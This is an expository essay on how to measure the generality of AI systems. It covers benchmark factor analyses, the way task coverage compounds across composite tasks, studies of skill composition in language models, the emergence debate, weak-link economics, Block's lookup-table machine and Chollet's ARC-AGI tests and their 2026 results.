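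Time is another complication, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92 percent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among the four latest, which included models trained to reason at length before answering. He suggests that models are becoming more specialized. They may be, but four models are far too few to show it, as he acknowledges, and his data end in 2025.

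After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, which he reads as a sign of specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. But much of this follows from how the component is calculated. It weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must sum to nearly zero. That forces the average correlation to be about −1/4 whatever the models are like, and he found −0.24. It is more interesting that competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school word problems with coding (0.53), although 19 models are a small sample for this too.

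### Size, training data and families of models

Expensive phones tend to have better cameras and screens than cheap ones. A factor analysis of phones would find a strong general factor, even though the camera and the screen are separate parts. The factor would mostly reflect how much the maker spent.

The size of a language model could have a similar effect. If two otherwise unrelated skills each correlated with size at 0.7, they would correlate with each other at about 0.49. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained about a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

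Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Subtracting the estimated effect of size from scores on 19 tasks lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation, but a substantial part remains.

Kearns also compared several factor models. In a standard one, a dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. The model Kearns prefers, which takes size into account, instead had two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent. But a version that ignored size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent. Both versions transformed the scores to allow for the way they flatten out near zero and 100 percent, so the transformation, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. This suggests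 that the number of abilities a factor analysis finds can depend on the scale of the scores.

Even a perfect correction for size wouldn't show whether success across tasks reflects one ability or many. Larger models might do better because size gives them a stronger general ability, in which case the correction would remove part of what we wanted to measure. Or they might do better because they have room for more separate skills. Both would produce the same correlation between size and performance.

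Training data could create a common factor in much the same way. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A larger collection usually contains more history, algebra and computer code, so a model trained on it may improve at all three even if it learns each separately. Thomson's elements might be facts and patterns in the text, and each benchmark would draw on a different but overlapping sample of them. Developers also adjust their models to do well on the same well-known benchmarks, and may not release models that do badly.

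Many models are also variants of the same few originals. Suppose a sample contains 50 variants of a strong model and 50 of a weak one. Nearly every pair of tests will have a correlation close to 1, but the sample has only two independent cases. Ilić and Gignac tried to limit this problem by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. They got much the same results with samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415, which suggests that near-copies don't explain the results. But variants with quite different names can still come from the same original, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 591.

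### What a factor can't show about one system

A factor describes how the members of a group differ. If the general factor accounts for 90 percent of the variance, it doesn't follow that 90 percent of what any one model does comes from a general ability.

Suppose three machines score 5, 10 and 15 percent on every test. A single general factor accounts for all of the variance in their scores, but with a pass mark of 80 percent, every machine's coverage is zero. A hundred identical copies of a machine that excels at every task would show no general factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

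Factor analysis can miss a weakness that every system has. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, researchers would have to leave that test out, and one factor could still account for 90 percent of the variance in the remaining tests.

To learn how one system works, researchers would have to study that system itself, for instance by disabling parts of it and seeing which tasks it then does worse. If the system were a bundle of separate abilities, disabling the part that translates would leave arithmetic intact. If disabling one part made the system worse at everything, the tasks would seem to share that part, though it might only read the instructions. Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality applies to a single system, but it describes the pattern of successes and not what produces them.

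Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators don't need to know what produces a model's success across tasks. They define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, and say that positing a hidden "intelligence" behind the observed performance adds nothing. In their main example, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One aims for good average performance across all three sports, one concentrates on handball and badminton, and one assumes a general "athletic intelligence". They say the third engineer fails because no finite set of numbers could capture the sports' conflicting demands. But their definition lets the hidden trait consist of several numbers, so one number for each sport would be enough. Those numbers wouldn't amount to a single ability, but the example doesn't show that a single ability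 is impossible.

They are right that measuring coverage doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but predicting how a machine will do on other tasks requires an assumption about how those tasks relate to the ones it has done. Dhar and colleagues make such an assumption too, since their mathematical argument that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees applies only to new tasks from the same distribution. A family wondering whether a machine that translates well could also calm a frightened child would need evidence that the two abilities occur together in similar machines, and the language model studies didn't test anything like calming a child.

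## How tasks combine, and what extra coverage adds

A composite task succeeds only if several basic tasks succeed, so a machine usually covers a smaller share of composite tasks than of basic ones. For example, a family hosting a relative from abroad may need a translator, a travel plan and clean sheets, and a machine that can't do laundry can't handle all of that on its own. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the household machine can do three of its six tasks (50 percent), but both tasks in only 3 of the 15 possible pairs (20 percent).

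### The simplest model

Suppose a machine covers a share c of a long list of basic tasks, and a composite task needs k tasks drawn independently from that list. The machine can do each drawn task with probability c, so the probability that it can do all of them is

c × c × … × c = cᵏ

This is also the share of such composites that it can do.

| Coverage of basic tasks | Composites of 2 | Composites of 10 | Composites of 100 |
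|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | almost none | almost none |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A machine needs about 93 percent coverage to do half of all ten-task composites, because 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.5. For composites of 100 tasks, it needs 99.3 percent.

An extra point of coverage adds more when a machine already covers a lot. Going from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.02 points to the share of ten-task composites it can do, while going from 90 to 91 percent adds about 4 points and from 99 to 100 percent nearly 10. Halving the share of tasks a machine fails roughly doubles the number of tasks it can combine with about the same success rate. At 90 percent coverage it can do 59 percent of five-task composites, and at 95 percent it can do 60 percent of ten-task composites.

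Ratios make the growth look more dramatic. If coverage rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, the share of task pairs the machine can do rises ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, though it still fails 99 percent of them.

The curve is steep but smooth, so a small gain in coverage always produces a small gain in composites. The model has no sudden jump at any level of coverage, though someone who saw only a machine at 50 percent and another at 99 percent might think there was one in between.

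### What the model leaves out

The model treats a passed task as one the machine always does correctly. A machine that gets 80 percent of the items right in every task has full coverage if the pass mark is 80 percent. But if its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only 11 percent of the time. Long composites therefore need a much higher pass mark than single tasks.

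Real jobs also draw on clusters of related tasks. Suppose half of all jobs consist of ten desk tasks and half of ten physical tasks, and a machine covers 99 percent of desk tasks and 1 percent of physical ones. Its average coverage is 50 percent, but it can do about 45 percent of the jobs. Giving each task an independent 50 percent chance of being covered would put that figure at only 0.1 percent. If every job instead needed nine desk tasks and one physical task, the machine could do fewer than 1 percent of them.

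There may be more than one way to do a step, as when someone brightens a room by raising the blinds or turning on a lamp. If each of ten steps has two methods and the machine has a 50 percent chance of being able to use each method, it has a 75 percent chance of completing each step and about a 6 percent chance of completing all ten. In logic, a few operations are enough to build all the others.

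People can also do the tasks a machine can't. A machine with 90 percent coverage can do 35 percent of ten-task composites alone, 74 percent if a person will take over one task, and 93 percent if the person will take over up to two. But someone has to notice which tasks the machine can't do, and that may take a lot of time.

All these corrections still assume that a machine that can do each part can also combine them. Researchers have tested this assumption directly on language models.

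### Combining skills in language models

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal gave a mathematical account of how models might come to combine skills. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills. A model that gets better at predicting text must then also get better at combining skills, including in many combinations that never appeared in its training data. A model ten times larger should handle roughly twice as many skills at once, which corresponds to halving the failure rate on each skill in the simple model above.

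The theory inspired *Skill-Mix*, a test by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023). They drew k skills at random from a list of 101, added one of 100 topics, and asked a model to show all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. One prompt asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Such prompts are hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer one with four skills.

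GPT-4 did best. The third column below raises the average share of skills it showed to the power k, as the simple model would:

| Skills requested | Average share of skills shown | Predicted full marks | Actual full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 36% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The prediction is good for two or three skills and too high for more. Each row is based on only 100 combinations, counting the best of three attempts, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the skills also have to share the limited space of a short text, and the assumption of independence doesn't account for that.

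Yu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was combining skills or repeating combinations from its training data. They made the test harder by removing common skills and giving no credit for any skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12 percent of the prompts that asked for five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that at most 7 percent of those combinations of skills and topic had appeared in a large body of training text. So even if GPT-4 had succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes would have been on new ones. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded the answers, though people spot-checked the grades.

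Combining different kinds of reasoning proved harder in later tests. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that each require one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. In one example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the model has to say how many items are electrical. Across 61 models, the median accuracy was above 85 percent on each step alone. The models got both separate steps right nearly 75 percent of the time, about the rate expected if errors on the two steps were independent, but answered only 42 percent of the combined questions correctly.

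People with no special training got both separate steps right 79 percent of the time and the combined questions right 83 percent of the time. Models also had almost no gap on two older tests whose two steps were of the same kind. So models seem to have trouble mixing kinds of reasoning, perhaps because such mixtures are rare in training data. The researchers examined the internal activity of two models and found that the combined questions mostly activated the parts associated with arithmetic and hardly any of those associated with common sense. The best of the 61 models got 90 percent on both separate steps and 73 percent on the combined questions. All 61 are small by current standards, and newer systems may do better.

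*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models fail a combined question after getting every step right separately. The rate fell from 72 to 39 percent between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, but did not improve between the two largest. Reasoning helped more, lowering the rate from 49 to 18 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. The problem can be much worse in robotics. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), four robot models were trained on demonstrations of every picking and placing skill they needed in a simulated scene. Their success rates were still 46.5 to 94.1 percentage points lower on undemonstrated combinations of those skills.

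### Learning to join the parts

If combining tasks is a separate skill, a model may have to practise it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of models trained by reward. One group practised single operations, such as inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3, and the other practised sequences, such as inserting a number, deleting another and inserting a third. Practising single operations often didn't help with sequences, while practising sequences also maintained or improved performance on single operations.

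The study found three sources of difficulty. An early error can spoil every later step, the model has to switch between operations, and some tasks require it to merge results from separate branches. Merging was the hardest. Models trained on single operations performed nearly all of those operations correctly, but their accuracy fell almost to zero on larger merging tasks.

Other results show that practice at combining skills can carry over to new combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of text. After reward training, models that already knew two functions could apply one to the result of the other in combinations they had never seen, and could chain more functions than they had practised. The ability also transferred to a different kind of task, provided the model knew that task's basic skills. *Select and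 Improve* (2026), however, reports that reward training extended a model's ability to combine steps only if the model had already seen some combined examples. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reward training can create the ability or only strengthen it.

How hard parts are to combine depends on their arrangement as well as their number, so a formula that depends only on k can't fully capture the difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Both (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) and 2 + (3 × (4 + 5)) use three operations, but the first splits the work evenly and the second nests it to the right. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and kept having trouble with expressions that nest to the right.

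Software can also help combine tasks. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses, the programs that surround a model and decide what it sees at each step. Their preferred harness keeps a long document outside the model and lets the model write code that sends short pieces to fresh copies of itself. After training on short tasks, the combined system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without the harness improved less. This works when a large task splits into pieces similar to those the model was trained on. With different harnesses, two products built on the same model can cover very different shares of composite tasks.

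### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some researchers have reported that abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Smaller models perform no better than chance at a task, and then a larger one does well. If this is right, making a model larger might do more than gradually improve its performance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must add two long numbers and gets credit only if all ten digits of the answer are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily with size, and its errors are independent, the scores look like this:

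| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

This is the cᵏ curve again. Partial credit for each digit would show steady improvement, while scoring only whole answers would show almost none and then a steep rise. Skill-Mix has a similar pattern. In its hardest condition, GPT-4 showed 84 percent of the skills but got full marks on only 29 percent of the prompts. A pass mark can produce an even sharper jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a gradually rising score turns a fail into a pass all at once when it crosses the threshold.

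*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures, but accepted that some real jumps might exist. Their critics have since looked for jumps that don't depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against how well a model predicts text rather than against model size. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only after the prediction error fell below a certain level. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a continuous score, the probability the model assigned to the right answer. This is good evidence of a threshold, though progress after a threshold can still be gradual.

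The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent for four successively larger models would fall below their cutoff for a jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a stronger challenge. The researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points. Even under a continuous measure, the runs on tasks such as addition fell into two groups, roughly those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. If more runs succeed as models get larger, the average score can rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

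A different model of how skills combine can also produce a sharp transition. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a system can combine skills only if a path of learned connections joins them. As connections are added to a network like this, its largest connected group can grow abruptly. If someone builds 250 bridges between random pairs of 1,000 islands, the largest connected group will contain at most a few dozen islands. With 1,000 bridges, it will contain about 800. Researchers don't yet know whether skills in real language models are connected in this way.

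The argument about scoring convincingly explains many reported jumps, especially on tasks with long answers and no partial credit, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes inside a model. Evidence for such changes has to come from continuous measures or from the model's internal workings. A steep rise in the share of composite tasks a model completes, such as whole freelance projects, isn't enough, because steady gains on the parts would also produce one.

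### When one weak step spoils the product

Economists have a similar model of work. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although nearly every other part worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used this as the image for a theory in which the value of a product depends on its tasks' qualities multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

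With ten tasks at a quality of 0.95 each, output is 0.60 of the maximum. If nine become perfect and the tenth drops to 0.5, output falls to 0.50, even though average quality is still 0.95. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, point out that when machines do some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. A worker with ten hours and ten tasks has one hour for each, but two hours for each if a machine does five. The extra time allows better work on the remaining tasks, which raises the value of the whole product, so the worker's income can rise. They conclude that forecasts that simply add up the tasks a machine can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

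*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of tasks matters too. In their model, a person has to check the machine's work, but only at the end of an unbroken chain of machine steps. Suppose three steps in a row each take a person an hour, and checking also takes an hour. The machine isn't worth using for any one step alone, since checking takes as long as doing the step. But if it does all three and starts again whenever the result is wrong, the expected time is 1/s³ hours, where s is its chance of getting each step right.

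That is less than three hours once s exceeds about 69 percent. At 69 percent the employer should use a person for every step, and at 70 percent the machine should do all three. The time saved at 70 percent is tiny, but the division of work changes completely, so a gradual improvement in the machine can cause an abrupt reorganization. If the three steps were scattered among others that only people can do, the employer would never use the machine, although its coverage would be the same.

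Demirer and colleagues found supporting evidence in records of AI use. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to one another. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those in which the suitable steps are scattered use AI for fewer of them. The results were similar in both of their datasets, although a language model generated the order of tasks in one and people who do the work documented it in the other.

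### Bottlenecks in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of weak links to economic growth. They assume that more of one task can only partly make up for less of another. A simple case is an economy with equally important tasks whose total output is the harmonic mean of the output of each. If every task starts with an output of 1 and machines make a share c of the tasks unlimited, total output is 1/(1 − c). The table compares this with the share of ten-task composites a machine can do alone:

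| Coverage | Composites done without people | Total output when people do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 100 |
| 100% | 100% | unlimited |

People freed from the automated tasks could move to the others, which would raise output further. At 90 percent coverage, output would reach 100 instead of 10, but it would still be finite. Unlimited output requires full coverage, but large gains come earlier. At 93 percent coverage, a machine working alone can do half of all ten-task composites.

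In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These preliminary numbers depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated in the past, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

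Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

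The last few percent of tasks may take the longest to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data and can eventually take over every task, but the share left to people shrinks more and more slowly. If that share were 10 percent after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would reach 1 percent in year 100. The model still produces explosive growth when capital also accumulates, so slow progress on the last tasks doesn't guarantee slow growth.

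Harm may require much less coverage than these benefits do. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link matters, breaking one can do great damage. Someone could use a machine that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system, even if the machine could do few of the tasks needed to run that system.

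## Doing known tasks and learning new ones

A coverage figure describes what a machine can do on the day of the test. Suppose two household machines each cover 50 percent of the six-task list, and neither can fold laundry. If someone shows the first machine a few times how to fold a shirt, it can fold the rest of the basket by evening. The second can't fold anything until its makers build it a new part. Most families would pay much more for the first machine, though the figure is the same for both.

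The figure also leaves out how a machine gained its abilities. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored table of conversations. People who see broad coverage as a sign of intelligence usually assume that the machine works out its answers instead.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the person replies,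 the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every remark. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they don't show that he can play chess.

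Block extended the idea to robots. A camera that records a grid of black and white dots can produce only a finite number of films of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each one. A robot with such a list could do whatever a person can do, so it would cover 100 percent of any list of human tasks, under any weights and any pass mark that people can reach. On Block's view, it would still have no intelligence. If he is right, coverage alone cannot prove that a machine is intelligent.

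The obvious objection is that the machine's list of conversations would be too long. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about what "intelligence" means.

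Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a real machine of this kind could keep talking. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. There are then roughly 2^(16.7t) possible conversations of t seconds, and every extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Shieber allowed one bit of storage in each Planck volume, a unit so small that he calls the assumption a gross overestimate. His results were:

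| Size of the table | How long it could converse |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | 37 seconds |
| A universe ten times wider | 37.2 seconds |
| Any size, allowing time for signals to cross the table | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | under 6 seconds |

Shieber writes in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a conversation of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

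Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block was attacking a definition and Shieber was asking what a test shows in the world we live in. Coverage is a measurement, so Shieber's question is more relevant here. If a machine talks sensibly for an hour about whatever people bring up, we can be confident it isn't looking up whole conversations.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, goes further and argues that the table, if it existed, would not have to be unintelligent. Suppose researchers write a program that models a human mind well enough to converse. An automatic procedure could run it on every possible input in advance and store the results, much as programmers sometimes replace a slow calculation with a table. Nobody would have to invent the replies. In his view, anyone who would credit the program with mental states should credit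 the table with them too. Block could answer that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling the table, and that the finished table only repeats the results. On both views, whether the table is intelligent depends on how its answers were produced, which a coverage figure doesn't record.

McDermott also reports a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to require that a machine store its knowledge in a reasonable amount of space. This would rule out Block's table but not a bundle, because five hundred ordinary programs and a switch to choose between them fit easily on a laptop.

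### A bundle and a learner

Two hypothetical machines can each do 500 of the 1,000 equally weighted tasks on a list. One is a bundle of separate programs, one for each task. The other is a learner that has so far picked up 500 tasks from instructions and examples. Testers then write 100 new tasks that neither the machines nor their makers have seen. They give each machine the same few examples of every task and check it on fresh items. The bundle does none of the new tasks and the learner does 40.

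| Tasks counted | Bundle | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 listed tasks | 50% | 50% |
| The 100 new tasks | 0% | 40% |
| All 1,100 together | 45% | 49% |
| The original list plus 1,000 new tasks, at the same rates | 25% | 45% |

The old figure showed none of the difference between the machines, and it would still show little of it if the new tasks were added to the list. The results on new tasks therefore need a separate figure. If new tasks kept arriving and nobody updated the bundle, the gap would eventually show up in ordinary coverage too.

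In this test, the makers must hand over the system, including its software, tools and stored notes, before the testers draw the tasks, and they can't change it afterwards. Otherwise, they could add a program for each of the 100 tasks and score 100 percent. The system itself may change during the test, because it has to change to learn. After a fixed amount of practice, the testers check it on items it hasn't practised. They should also give people the same tasks under the same conditions.

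Chollet distinguishes a system that can handle situations it hasn't met from one that can handle situations its developers haven't met either. He calls the second, more demanding ability "developer-aware generalization". The distinction matters because an engineer who has seen a test can write rules that handle every item on it, even though those items are new to the program.

With 100 new tasks, the learner's 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. A more serious uncertainty is how new the tasks are. A machine that already translates into five languages may need to learn very little to add a sixth, but a great deal to mend a bicycle. Testers therefore need to say how the new tasks differ from familiar ones. They also need a constant supply of new tasks, because a task is no longer new once its details are public.

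### How makers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill at a known task. One way is to build in knowledge. For example, an engineer can work out how to solve a type of puzzle from an intelligence test and program the method. The program will pass the test, but only the engineer has shown intelligence.

The other way is to supply more data. A program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game without being able to do anything else. It resembles Block's table but is more practical, because it needs only enough examples for each new situation to be similar to a stored one.

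Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Skill is better evidence of the ability to learn in people than in machines, because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other difficult things. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to what its makers put in.

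Chollet thinks that a test with more tasks still measures only skill if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for many tasks as they would for one. This is a little too strong, since writing a thousand separate programs takes far more work than writing one. If a small team's system covers a very long list of tasks, the tasks probably share some methods. But we can only conclude this if we know how much preparation went into the system, which Chollet wants testers to account for.

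### Chollet's measure, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks, over a stated scope. Leaving out some detail, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average. Chollet recommends tasks that people can do, because he doubts that any system, human or artificial, is good at everything. The *value* of a task reflects how much the evaluator cares about it, like a weight in a coverage figure. *Skill* is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.

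The other three terms compare lengths of programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 100 bits long. The system's *priors* are the share of those 100 bits that it had from the start. A large store of irrelevant knowledge adds hardly anything to this share. *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives during training and doesn't already have. Repeated lessons therefore count as experience only for a slow learner that hasn't yet absorbed what they teach.

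*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the 100 bits still missing given the simplest program that fits the training examples and everything the system started with. Chollet illustrates this with labeled numbers. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short rule that labels positive numbers "true" and all others "false" fits both examples, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 labeled "true". A longer program that gives each new number the label of the nearest training example would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. If the simplest rule from training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

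The three systems below end up doing the same task equally well. The numbers are invented, and value and skill are both set to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learner with little preparation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| A learner with a lot of preparation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| A bundle with a program for the task | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

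Preparing a system for a task lowers its score in two ways, because it raises the system's priors and reduces how much the system has to generalize. The bundle in the earlier example would therefore score zero on all 500 tasks it can do.

The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might receive, weighted by how likely each one is. A course that never gets the system to the required skill contributes nothing, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets partial credit.

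Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Chollet offers it mainly as a guide to fair comparison. He recommends that testers pick systems with similar starting knowledge and the same scope, set a skill level that all of them can reach, and see which one needs the least experience to reach it.

Being well prepared also does not raise a score on this measure. A nurse who already knows how to treat a burn is more useful in an emergency than a brilliant beginner, but Chollet's formula would give the beginner a higher score. Chollet accepts that other definitions of intelligence may be valid for other purposes. He also leaves out computing time and energy, though he suggests researchers could add them.

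### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to put these ideas into practice. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, the rule is to find the shape that appears most often. The test taker gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 cells on a side, and each cell can be one of ten colours. The test taker has three attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

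The first version had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Chollet wrote most tasks by hand because, if a program had generated them, someone might have worked out its method and solved them all at once. To be fair to both people and machines, the tasks assume only knowledge that humans seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry. The tasks use no words and no pictures of real things.

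There was little evidence about how well people did. Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each task, and that people could apparently solve most tasks on the first try without practice. He hoped to test a proper sample later. No machine-learning method of the time seemed able to make progress on the tasks.

Machines have since caught up on that version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent in July 2026 results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. A second version, from 2025, kept the grids but made the puzzles harder. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grid puzzles with interactive games. A player gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

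People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper on the test. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent, compared with 97.5 percent on version 1 in the same set of results. The two scores may not be directly comparable, but the gap suggests that mastering the grid puzzles had not made the model good at unfamiliar problems in general.

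In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds a third result, for the adapter with the model's reasoning effort set to "none":

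| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | about $19,000 |
| Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | not given |

### Learning, preparation or software

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that one of its own reports did too. But Sol used the Standard harness, without the adapter that Astra had. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, about 55 points more than Sol. The adapter added another 37 points. These figures don't show how much it would have added to Sol's score.

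The adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and doesn't seem to supply solutions to the games. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they were slow to learn. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting with both harnesses, and on those it used 49 percent fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) with the adapter. That fits the idea that the Standard harness makes it repeat work. The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9 percent figure is a better guide to what Astra can do with suitable software.

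Kriuk would object that people designed that software. He argues that when a model adapts to a task through prompts, extra training or retrieved documents, someone has to choose them, so the human "has been moved, not removed". This objection applies less here than in many other cases, because if OpenAI's engineers made their choices once for all the games, the model still had to discover each game's rules by itself.

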